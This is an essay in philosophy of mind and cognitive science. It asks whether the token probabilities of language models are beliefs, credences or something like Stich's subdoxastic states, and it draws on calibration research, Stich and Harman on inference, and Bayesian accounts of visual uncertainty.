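# Subdoxastic States, Inferential Promiscuity and the Token Probabilities of Language Models

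## Beliefs, credences and the probabilities a language model computes

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this item comes next. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might put 0.7 on "Canberra". A person who was 70 percent sure of Canberra would draw on the same level of confidence when saying how sure they were, deciding whether to look up the answer, or planning a visit to the Australian parliament, which sits in the capital. The 0.7 might similarly affect how the model handles all of these tasks, or it might only help to pick the next word. Philosophers call a state subdoxastic when it carries information that helps to produce beliefs but is cut off from most of a thinker's reasoning, and the 0.7 could be something like that.

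### Belief and credence

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case. This includes mundane beliefs as well as convictions, such as the belief that we have heads, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). People believe propositions, and a proposition is roughly the meaning that a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition.

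On the most common view, believing a proposition requires an internal representation of it that is ready for use, both in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what the believer wants. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describe this role by what typically causes a belief (mostly evidence), what actions the belief causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. For example, someone walks to the fridge because they want a beer and think there is one inside. Other philosophers care less about what is in the head and identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions, such as assenting when asked, showing surprise if the proposition turns out false, and relying on it in plans. On either view, the 0.7 would have to make a difference in more than one place.

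Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The standard way to determine this number is by betting. If your credence that a restaurant is open is 0.75, you should be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. A strong belief is also harder to dislodge with new evidence than a weak one. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes believing with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France from believing that the chance of Paris being in France is 99 percent. In the first case the number is the strength of the belief, and in the second it is part of what is believed. The distinction matters for models because a model can write "I am 70 percent sure" whether or not any of its internal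 states has that strength.

Some economists and philosophers treat credences only as numbers that an observer works out from a person's choices. Others treat them as real mental states that help to cause those choices. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean the causal kind, since they want insight into how the model processes a question. Asking what the 0.7 affects also assumes the causal kind.

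### From scores to a word

The items in a model's vocabulary are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks, some tens of thousands of them. The network turns each token of the input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers, which combine information from earlier positions in the text with what is already at each position. From the final vector at the last position it computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

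$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. Exponentiating makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives that token's probability. At temperature 2, the logits are halved before the same steps.

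| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

(The last column adds to 1.01 because of rounding.) The order of the cities stays the same, but "Canberra" falls from two chances in three to about one in two. The network does the same computation in both cases, so anyone who wants to read a credence off the output has to specify which temperature to use. Keeling and Street suggest the temperature used in training, typically 1, because training adjusted the network to make the probabilities at that temperature accurate.

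The program then draws a token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability. At temperature 1, "Canberra" takes up 67 percent of the line, so the dart usually lands there, but it lands on "Sydney" about one throw in four. The program adds the drawn token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If the token was "Canberra", the text now contains that word but no record of the 0.67, so the number itself can affect what happens later only through a route inside the network.

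### Tokens and propositions

A token probability is the probability a model assigns to one possible next piece of text, given the text so far, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* distinguishes sentences, which are pieces of syntax that need interpretation before they mean anything, from propositions, which are already meaningful. Tokens are also pieces of syntax, usually smaller than a sentence. Aboulalaâ accordingly describes a token probability of 0.7 as an estimated frequency of a token, and denies that it is a degree of belief.

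A token's probability can differ from a credence even in the Canberra case. "The capital of Australia is" has many good continuations that do not begin with the name of a city, such as "a planned city called Canberra" or "not Sydney, as people often assume". A model could assign a probability of 0.7 to "Canberra", 0.3 to openings like these, and zero to any wrong answer. The 0.3 would then reflect the variety of English phrasing, not doubt about geography.

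Hofweber and colleagues propose a way across the gap. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent ("yes", "sure", "yeah") and separately of all those that dissent, and ignore the rest. The model's credence in p is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{\text{assent}}{\text{assent} + \text{dissent}}$$

If the assenting replies total 0.6, the dissenting ones 0.2, and evasions take up the other 0.2, the credence is 0.75.

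Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it. They point out that replies such as "probably" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the proposition, and that there is no obvious rule for merging a 0.7 on "yes" with a 0.12 on "probably". Hofweber and colleagues have a decent answer, which is that they leave out hedged replies on purpose so that one can then ask whether a model's hedges match its credence. The objection from rewording is harder to answer. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" are questions about the same proposition, but models give different probabilities after each, and the formula includes no basis for preferring either wording.

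Even a formula that met these objections would leave the Canberra question open. It would convert token probabilities into a number for a proposition in any model that puts some probability on "yes" or "no", whatever else that probability does. Hofweber and colleagues do not claim otherwise, since they offer the formula on the assumption that the model has beliefs.

### Three ways of getting a number

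*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods for measuring a model's confidence in an answer and sorts them into three kinds, according to whether they use token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, or the model's own statement of its confidence.

Token probability is the most direct of these measures. When an answer has several tokens, researchers often combine the probabilities by taking their geometric mean, as *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) does. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a joint probability of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6. The geometric mean keeps long answers from scoring low merely for their length.

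To measure agreement, the researcher asks the same question many times. If 70 answers out of 100 are "Canberra", the confidence is 0.7. For one-token answers at temperature 1, with no tokens excluded from the draw, this share approaches the token probability as the number of samples grows. For longer answers, the share can be a better measure of confidence in a proposition than the token probabilities are, because the researcher can count different wordings together. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) does this with a second language model that reduces "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" to a single answer.

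Verbal confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The program samples the tokens in a reply such as "90%" as it does any others, and nothing in the procedure forces that figure to match the token probability of the answer. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (small by current standards) report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

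Both the choice of method and details within a method can decide the result. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept each answer fixed, and changed only the text in front of it when they computed its token probability. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence level. The ranking of answers also changed, with the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rising from 0.568 to 0.757. For verbal confidence in the same answers, that chance was 0.702, so on average verbal confidence did better than token probability computed after the bare question and worse than token probability computed after the original prompt. Most of the shift between the two token probability results came from the wording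 of the instruction.

A person's credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't rise fivefold because the question is worded differently, so the result is strong evidence against treating the raw token probability of an answer as a credence. It is weaker evidence about whether a model has some steadier internal state of confidence, because the token probability depends both on how likely the answer is to be right and on how likely that wording is to appear at that point.

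### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent of them are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

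Base models, which have been trained only to predict text, are often well calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives its favoured answers 70 percent probability on a class of questions, but only 60 percent of those answers are right. Moving some probability to other answers would reduce the penalty, and if that adjustment is easy to learn, training should produce it. The adjustment has to begin with the first token of the reply. The explanation therefore requires the network to have information, before producing that token, about how its answers are likely to be distributed, but not about which answer is correct.

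Later training tends to make calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, while calibration error rose by 13.1%.

Even good calibration would not make the number the model's own degree of belief. Calibration describes how well a set of numbers matches a set of outcomes, not what the numbers do inside the system that produces them. An engineer can often improve a model's calibration just by choosing a better temperature, without changing the network. A model could also be calibrated because it imitates how a calibrated person talks, a possibility that Keeling and Street take from earlier work on verbal confidence. Hofweber and colleagues make the underlying point with tracks in the snow, which carry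 reliable information about the local wildlife even though the snow has no beliefs.

### Decoding information and using it

Researchers need other tools to find out what a number does inside a model. One is the probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read some quantity from the model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes how to build a probe for truth. Researchers feed a model true and false statements, take the vector for each from a chosen layer, and train the probe to classify each statement as true or false using only its vector.

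Activation steering is an intervention in which researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. They then check whether the output changes as one would expect if the model used what the vector encodes.

A successful probe shows that researchers can decode information from a model's activations, but not that later layers use it, or use it as a belief. Keeling and Street note that a probe for truth would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with what is true. A similar problem arises for confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that calibration and verbal confidence correspond to orthogonal directions in a model's activations. A probe could then read how likely an answer is to be right from a model whose stated confidence tracks something else. Steering experiments give more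 direct evidence of use, but each tests only the behaviour that the researchers measure. For example, a vector that raises the confidence percentage a model writes down may not change whether it decides to search for the answer.

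## Stich's distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states

People have internal states that affect one judgment but not others that seem closely related. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, the philosopher Stich (1978) called such states subdoxastic when they help to produce beliefs. (*Doxa* is Greek for belief or opinion.) He wanted to explain why people find it obvious that these states are not beliefs, and to persuade psychologists, who had mostly ignored the distinction, that it marks a real difference in how the mind works.

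Theories of knowledge had already left room for subdoxastic states. Many beliefs are inferred from other beliefs, as when someone concludes from a wet street that it rained in the night. But not every belief can be inferred from an earlier one, because the chain has to start somewhere. Descartes and many philosophers after him took the starting points to be beliefs about one's own mind, such as how things seem to look. Some later philosophers included ordinary perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there is a pig nearby when a pig comes into view. Either way, something has to happen between light reaching the eye and the belief forming. Philosophers had said little about this process, probably because they considered it a matter for psychology.

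### Grammar, depth and pupils

Stich's first example is grammar. After seeing a few grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, people can sort new ones with impressive consistency. English speakers, for instance, accept "John likes himself" and reject "John's mother likes himself" (the example is from Barrios's *Knowledge of Grammar and Concept Possession*). Linguists explain the difference with a rule about where a word like "himself" can stand in relation to the phrase it refers back to. Most speakers could not state this rule, and if asked what is wrong with the second sentence, they can only say that it sounds wrong. Their judgment that the sentence is wrong is a belief. Stich supposes that it is produced with the help of psychological states that store information about the grammar of their language, and he classes these states as subdoxastic.

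Depth perception works in a similar way. One cue to how far away things are is binocular disparity, the difference between the views from our two eyes. The vision researcher Béla Julesz isolated this cue by randomly filling grids of 100 by 100 cells with black and white dots. He showed one copy of a grid to each eye. When the copies were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section appeared in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift. Because the dots were random, neither copy contained any information about depth by itself. The viewers believe that some dots look nearer than others, but they cannot say why. Some process must have compared the two images, and the states that record the disparity are subdoxastic too.

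The last example is a study by the psychologist Eckhard Hess, described in *Emotional expressions beyond facial muscle actions* (Kret, 2015). Hess showed a group of men pictures that included two of the same young woman, one with her pupils enlarged and the other with them shrunk. The men preferred the woman with large pupils and called her "prettier" and "softer", but were unaware that anyone had altered the pictures. Stich infers that some state recorded the size of the pupils and influenced what the men believed about her looks.

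Hess's finding has not held up well. Cossu, Trupia and Estes (2024), in *Beauty is in the iris*, point out that his 1965 article did not measure attractiveness and that his 1975 article reported no statistics. In six preregistered experiments, they found the opposite effect. In one, 252 people chose between two photographs of the same person in different poses and preferred the one with small pupils 60 percent of the time. In another, 257 students rated faces an average of 51.8 out of 100 with small pupils and 48.0 with large ones. Small pupils seem to help because they leave more of the iris visible, which makes the eyes look brighter. *Judging a book by its cover* offers some support for Hess. Researchers arranged for a psychology book to appear with two versions of a woman's photograph on the cover, and a larger share of the men than of the women had chosen the version with large pupils.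 But that difference could exist even if most men preferred small pupils.

Stich's argument requires only that pupil size can influence people without their noticing, whichever pupils they prefer, and the newer studies support this. None of the readers who tried to guess the purpose of the book experiment got it right. The British Psychological Society reports that in experiments by Colombatto and Scholl, faces with large pupils reached awareness sooner, yet only two of the 60 participants noticed any difference in the eyes, and one of them mentioned eye colour.

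### Access to consciousness

Stich thinks people go by two properties when they decide whether a state is a belief. One is access to consciousness. If you believe something, you will generally say it is true when asked, provided you understand the question, are paying attention and want to cooperate. Adults can also say whether they believe it. This is a separate ability, since toddlers can often agree that something is true but cannot answer "Do you believe that?" Someone who is temporarily paralysed or wants to lie will not give the honest answer aloud, but the question will still usually bring the thought to mind.

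The unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis look like a counterexample. Stich replies that a belief is something a person would have access to if no psychological mechanism were blocking it, and psychoanalysts explain unconscious beliefs by such a mechanism. He accepts that if psychologists found a mechanism blocking our access to the rules of grammar, we might decide that we had believed the rules all along. He thinks we would be much more reluctant to accept that some beliefs are inaccessible by nature.

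Grammatical rules and binocular disparity clearly fail this test. If speakers were aware of the rules they use, linguists could write grammars far more easily. People are also unaware of binocular disparity and are aware only of how near or far things look.

The pupils are a harder case. Someone looking at Hess's photographs might well notice the difference if you asked which pupils were larger. Ordinary beliefs are similar. You were probably not thinking about your mother's maiden name a minute ago, but you would recall it if asked. If access were the only test, the state that records pupil size could reasonably count as a belief.

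Stich admits that the intuition against calling the state a belief is weaker here than in the other examples, but he still thinks the cases differ. A question about the maiden name brings up a belief you already had, whereas a question about the pupils makes you form a new one, perhaps with the help of the subdoxastic state. Since people answer both questions correctly, their answers can't show which belief they already had. Stich therefore looks at what people could do with the information before anyone asked. If one of Hess's subjects already believed that the pupils were larger in one photograph, and then noticed that the earlobes were larger too, he could conclude that several features of the face were enlarged. But he is unlikely to conclude this unless he first becomes aware of the pupils.

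### Inferential promiscuity

The pupil state lacks the other property that Stich attributes to beliefs, inferential integration. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help you infer almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose you believe that the bakery on your street is closed today. You can infer from this that your neighbour Anna is in Lisbon, a seemingly unrelated fact, if you learn that she owns the bakery and closes it only when she visits Lisbon. Similarly, for nearly any propositions p and q, someone who believes p can infer q once they become convinced that if p, then q. People also generalise from particular cases, which gives them many more ways to infer one belief from another. A person's beliefs therefore form a network in which each belief could lead to almost any other.

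Stich's claim concerns the inferences people can draw, whether or not they draw them. He grants that people overlook many consequences of their beliefs, often reason badly, and may be psychologically unable to make some logically valid inferences.

To show that subdoxastic states differ from beliefs, Stich compares a stored rule of grammar with a belief in the same rule. The comparison involves Noam Chomsky, the linguist who described a speaker's competence as knowledge of their language. Stich had argued in *What Every Speaker Knows* (1971) that speakers do not know their grammar in the way they know that 7 + 5 = 12.

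Suppose that your language system stores a rule, r, and that you have never studied linguistics. You then become convinced that if r is true, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The stored rule and your new belief together imply that Chomsky is seriously mistaken, but you do not draw this conclusion, because the rule does not combine with your belief. A linguist who believes both r and the conditional will probably draw it, even if the linguist is wrong about r and nobody's language system contains it.

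| Person | Language system stores r? | Believes r? | Believes "if r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken"? | Likely to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speaker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Linguist who is right about r | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linguist who is wrong about r | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even linguists do not draw on their stored rules when they reason. Stich imagines a linguist who believes that no transformational rule (a rule that turns one sentence structure into another) has a certain feature. If she came to believe in a rule that had it, she would probably give up the generalisation. But if her language system merely stored such a rule, she could go on defending the generalisation for years, even though the rule was a counterexample and she used it every time she spoke.

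Missing concepts may explain why most speakers don't believe the rules of their grammar, but they cannot explain why the speaker in Stich's example fails to draw the conclusion about Chomsky. Barrios argues that most speakers don't believe the rules because the rules involve technical concepts from the theory of syntax, such as "binding", and nobody can believe a proposition without having the concepts it contains. But Stich's speaker already believes something about r, namely what would follow if it were true. By Barrios's own principle, this speaker must have the concepts in r, yet they still don't draw the conclusion from the stored rule.

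A better objection is that language systems may not store rules at all. Stich assumes that they do to keep the example simple, but says in a footnote that he suspects this is false. Barrios cites the philosopher Michael Devitt, who argues that there is no evidence that speakers represent the principles of their grammar. If Devitt is right, the Chomsky case describes something that never happens. It would still illustrate isolation, but the evidence that people actually have isolated states would have to come from elsewhere, such as vision.

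Other philosophers think that speakers do believe the rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* sets out one of their arguments. We understand sentences we have never heard before, and these philosophers say the best explanation is that we work out what a new sentence means from what we already believe about its words and structure. Stich could accept most of this explanation, since he agrees that speakers have stored information that helps to produce beliefs about what other people have said. But the argument doesn't show that speakers can use this information for anything else. According to the encyclopedia, the information seems to serve only one purpose, understanding the sentences we encounter.

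### What can produce the state

So far the examples have been about what a state can lead to. Stich also looks at what can lead to a state, using the random dots as his example. Suppose a state in someone's visual system represents that a dot on the left retina is five seconds of arc (1/720 of a degree) further towards the nose than the matching dot on the right retina. Call this proposition d. A person could also come to *believe* d in many ways. A researcher they trust might tell them, or they might read it off an instrument. Almost any belief p could lead them to believe d, if they also believed that if p, then d.

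None of this would put the visual system into the state that represents d. That state depends on the light reaching the two eyes, and Stich thinks that most likely no belief can lead to it by inference. The same limit is easy to notice in some visual illusions. Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, discuss the Ponzo illusion, in which two bars of equal length lie across a picture of a railway track receding into the distance. The upper bar looks longer, even after you have measured both bars and become certain that they are equal.

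Fodor later made this kind of limit central to his account of perception in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*. A process is informationally encapsulated if it cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the system, such as the person's beliefs. Encapsulation limits what information a process can use, whereas Stich's inferential isolation also limits which inferences a state can contribute to. In principle, a process could use none of a person's beliefs yet produce a result that the person can use in any reasoning. For example, a person can reason freely from the belief that one patch of dots looks nearer, even though it came from an encapsulated process.

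Stich accepts that the visual state represents d, although the person does not believe d. On his view, saying that a state represents something means that it resembles the corresponding belief in some interesting way, for example in its normal causes or some of its effects. The resemblance can be slight, and how much is enough depends on the purpose of the description. Two states can therefore represent the same thing even when only one of them is a belief.

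### Limited contact

Subdoxastic states help to cause beliefs, so they have some contact with them, which Stich describes as "specialized and limited". Stored grammatical information contributes to beliefs about what someone has said and about whether a sentence is grammatical. The disparity state leads to beliefs about apparent depth, and perhaps about a few other aspects of what a person sees. Stich is willing to call some of these steps inferences. But the states lack the enormous range of further inferences that a belief with the same content would make possible.

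Stich pictures the mind as one large system of beliefs, all accessible to consciousness and able to combine with each other, alongside separate special-purpose systems. Subdoxastic states may interact a good deal within their own system, but they have only a few connections to the person's beliefs, and probably fewer still, or none, to the states of other special-purpose systems.

Isolation is therefore a matter of degree, and one connection does not show that a state is integrated. If a model's token probability affected both the next word and the confidence figure the model writes afterwards, it would have two uses, but the disparity state may have two uses as well. One missing connection would not show that the probability was isolated either, since people often fail to use what they believe. Integration depends on how wide a range of uses is open to the state, and Stich does not say how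 wide the range has to be.

### Harman's objection

Some philosophers would not accept that the states behind perception fall short of being beliefs. Harman (1973), in *Thought*, gave an argument that seems to erase the distinction. It can be put in three steps:

1. Perception is inference, and the inference starts from the stimulation of the sense organs.
2. Inference relates only beliefs.
3. So the states involved in perception are beliefs, including the stimulations themselves.

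There is a good case for treating perception as inference. Harman points out that we judge how far away things are from cues such as which surfaces overlap others and how fine their texture looks. These cues make it reasonable to suppose that the objects are where we take them to be, just as good premises support a conclusion. Ludwig and Munroe, who reject this view, describe another example that its supporters use. An object's apparent size is proportional to its apparent distance multiplied by the angle it takes up on the retina. If two objects take up the same angle but one looks twice as far away, that one also looks twice as large. The visual system behaves as if it were using this formula to calculate size.

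Descartes would have agreed that we infer what is around us, but he would have started the inference from beliefs about how things look. Harman thinks some of the inference must happen earlier, because cues such as overlap help to determine how things look. He finds no more basic kind of visual experience that it could start from, so he traces it back to the retina. Since the perceiver uses retinal stimulations "in the way one uses beliefs in inference", Harman sees some reason to say that the perceiver believes them.

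Stich largely agrees with Harman that perception involves inference, but for different reasons. Harman argues that this use of the word "inference" is natural, particularly now that people say computers infer things. Stich replies that the answer depends on whether the processes in perception resemble those by which people form new beliefs from old ones. This is an empirical question, and in 1978 he thought that early computer models of perception and problem solving made the resemblance plausible.

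Stich rejects the second step. If the states behind perception take part in inference, he says, we should conclude that inference can involve states other than beliefs, rather than that the states behind perception are beliefs.

This reply requires Stich to give up the principle that inference relates only beliefs, which he himself thinks is part of the ordinary concept of belief. Harman keeps the principle but has to give up the common view of which states are beliefs. Stich's choice seems better to me, if only because the principle is doubtful even for everyday reasoning.

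Ludwig and Munroe, for instance, count suppositions among the states that people reason from. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that the trains are on strike, and works out that they would have to drive, has reasoned from something they do not believe.

Ludwig and Munroe attack the first step instead. They argue that to infer something, a thinker has to take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Otherwise one thought has merely led to another, as when one idea reminds you of another. They deny that a part of the visual system can meet this condition, since it is not a thinker. Kiefer defends the opposite view in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, drawing on Harman's own account of inference. He argues that perceptual inference differs from the familiar kind mainly in being unconscious, and that consciousness may not be essential to inference.

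Stich's distinction holds whether or not the processes in early vision are inferences. If they are not, the states involved in them have even fewer inferential connections to beliefs than he allowed.

The dispute between Stich and Harman is partly verbal, since Harman could call retinal stimulations beliefs and then distinguish two kinds of belief, one integrated and the other isolated. But whatever the states are called, an ordinary speaker still could not use rule r to draw conclusions about Chomsky, and psychologists would need a new word for the states that people can use in this way. Whether the two kinds of state differ psychologically is a factual question, and Stich complains that Harman never addresses it.

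Harman also has trouble saying what the perceiver believes. He rejects the obvious answer, that the perceiver believes their retina is being stimulated in a certain way, because most people know nothing about their retinas. He suggests instead that the stimulations are representations that we may never be able to put into words. Stich thinks the content is easy enough to state, but that calling it a belief sounds wrong because people have no access to it and can hardly reason from it. Any other sentence Harman proposed would sound wrong for the same reason. By treating these states as a special case, Harman has in effect admitted that they differ from ordinary beliefs.

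### Why the two properties go together

In Stich's examples, the states that people can report and become aware of are also the ones they can reason from freely. He ends his paper by asking whether this is an accident or whether one underlying mechanism explains both abilities. He suspects that it is no accident, but he offers no argument and says that if he inferred this view, he is not conscious of the premises.

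Later philosophers have proposed other ways to distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states. Gareth Evans's test is whether a state can serve many different projects, Martin Davies's is whether the person has the concepts needed to express its content, and Declan Smithies's is whether it is accessible to consciousness. In a post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Smithies imagines someone with a state that has one of Stich's two properties but not the other. This person is disposed to judge that a certain principle of syntax is true and believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. If such a case is possible, a system could correctly report the content of one of its states and still be unable to reason from it.

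## Graded information in early vision and grammar

Stich's examples are all-or-nothing. The language system either stores rule r or does not, and the visual state represents one particular displacement of a dot. Token probabilities are graded, so comparing them with Stich's examples is only useful if early vision and grammar contain graded information too. Vision almost certainly does. Its signals are noisy, and the brain seems to track how noisy they are. This affects what people see, what they choose and how sure they feel, though they mostly can't say how.

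### Three ways of being cut off

Fodor held that the mind contains modules, which are special-purpose systems such as those for vision and language. They work quickly and automatically, and pass their results to the general-purpose system in which people form beliefs and make plans. On his account, modules are encapsulated, and the rest of the mind has little access to their intermediate steps. Limited access can mean that the steps are isolated from a person's reasoning, or that the person cannot report them. Encapsulation, isolation and unreportability can each occur without the others.

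The Ponzo illusion illustrates all three. The upper bar still looks longer after you measure the bars and find them equal, so the process that estimates their length is encapsulated, at least from this knowledge. Its result is not isolated, though, since you could infer from how the bars look that the picture comes from a psychology textbook. On the usual explanation, the upper bar looks longer because the converging rails make it seem further away. If the visual system uses a value for that distance, you can neither report the value nor reason from it.

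The persistence of an illusion is therefore evidence of encapsulation but not of isolation. A person's failure to report a state is not enough to show isolation either, since the state could affect many of their choices without their knowing.

### How the visual system weighs its cues

Bayesian theories of perception treat seeing as an inference from noisy signals to their probable causes. The system starts from a prior, the probability of each possible cause before the signals arrive, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the signals given that cause. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, use the example of judging an approaching car's speed. If cars on this road usually go at about 50 miles per hour, a blurred glimpse should produce an estimate close to 50, while a clear view should count for more than the prior.

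The same reasoning applies when two cues bear on one quantity. Suppose they give the estimates $s_1$ and $s_2$, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. If no value was more probable than any other beforehand, the best combined estimate is

$$\hat{s} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2, \qquad w_1 = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad w_2 = 1 - w_1$$

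The quantity $1/\sigma^2$ is a cue's reliability, so each cue counts in proportion to its reliability.

A person looking at a sloping tabletop might get a slope estimate of 30 degrees from binocular disparity, with a standard deviation of 2, and one of 40 degrees from the texture of the wood, with a standard deviation of 4. The reliabilities are 1/4 and 1/16, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the combined estimate is 32 degrees. Its standard deviation is about 1.8 degrees, smaller than that of either cue alone. If the table were further away, disparity would be a poorer guide to depth, and its standard deviation might rise to 4. The weights would then be equal and the combined estimate would be 35 degrees, even though the estimate from each cue was the same as before.

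Someone looking at the table doesn't know that disparity had 80 percent of the weight, but that weight still affects how steep the table looks, and so whether they would put a glass down on it.

Two supporters of the idea that perception represents probabilities wrote *Is perception probabilistic?* with two sceptics (Rahnev, Block and colleagues, 2021). The paper says that people's judgments usually lie closer to the more reliable cue. But the weights people give to cues need not be accurate. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* reports that people treat their hearing as more precise than it is.

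Good cue combination does not prove that the brain represents probabilities. Lippl and colleagues point out that a theorist who is free to choose the prior and the likelihood can describe any computation as Bayesian inference. The visual system might also rely on a stand-in for uncertainty, such as contrast. Faint images are usually harder to judge, so trusting them less would work most of the time. It would not always work because, as the supporters in the joint paper note, looking at an image for longer reduces uncertainty without changing the contrast.

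Lippl and colleagues propose two tests for whether a state represents uncertainty. The state should respond to uncertainty whatever the source, whether fog, darkness or a hurried glance. It should also make it easier to learn new tasks in which the same uncertainty matters. This second test resembles Stich's idea of integration, because both concern whether information that serves one purpose is available for others. But the test is much less demanding, since the new tasks could all be perceptual, whereas a belief can combine with beliefs on any subject.

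### From visual cortex to choices

Uncertainty affects some choices. In one type of experiment that Lippl and colleagues describe, a person or animal watches a cloud of moving dots and must indicate their average direction. A correct answer earns a large reward and a wrong one earns nothing, but the participant can also skip the question for a smaller, certain reward. If the two rewards are 10 and 7, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70 percent. Both humans and animals skip more often when they are likely to be wrong, for example because the dots appeared briefly. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2009), in *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System*, let people choose which of two noisy images to judge and found that they could improve their performance by choosing the less uncertain one.

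These results don't show whether people are using a measure of uncertainty from within vision or just noticing that the dots were on the screen for a very short time. To find out, researchers have tried to read the uncertainty directly from visual cortex. They first model how each part of the cortex responds to different orientations and how much those responses vary. They then show someone a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) and use the model to calculate how probable each orientation is, given the brain activity. The width of the resulting probability distribution measures how uncertain the information in visual cortex is.

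Van Bergen, Jehee and their co-workers did this with people in brain scanners, and Walker and colleagues did it with neural recordings from monkeys. The monkeys' task shows why uncertainty should matter. They sorted gratings into two categories with the same average orientation, one with a narrow spread of orientations and the other with a wide one. Suppose the categories have standard deviations of 3 and 12 degrees. If a viewer's own error has a standard deviation of 1 degree, gratings that look tilted more than about 5 degrees from the average probably belong to the wide category. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the best boundary moves out to about 13 degrees. A grating that looks tilted 8 degrees from the average should therefore go in the wide category when the view is clear and in the narrow one when it is poor.

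In the human and monkey studies, the width of the decoded distribution predicted choices as the best strategy would require. Rahnev and colleagues report that the most likely orientation did not change with uncertainty, so it could not have produced this effect by itself, and that contrast could not explain it either. However, *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity* reports that lower contrast led to wider decoded distributions in an experiment with gratings at 1, 5 and 10 percent contrast.

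A decoded distribution is still the researchers' calculation, and the brain may never compute it. Probes in language models raise the same difficulty. The link with choices makes it more likely that the brain uses the information, but it is only a correlation, and the form the information takes is unclear. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* suggests that the variability of neural responses could represent uncertainty. This variability is highest when there is no stimulus and falls as contrast or attention increases.

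### Confidence and its errors

People's reports of confidence also reflect uncertainty in visual cortex. In another scanning experiment, 32 people saw a grating for a second and a half. After a six-second wait, they turned a bar to match its orientation and then marked their confidence on a continuous scale. They reported more confidence when the decoded distribution was narrower. Activity in the insula, the anterior cingulate and prefrontal cortex, all outside the visual system, was linked to both the decoded uncertainty and the reported confidence. The decoded measure is crude, though, as its correlation with how much people's orientation judgments varied was only 0.13.

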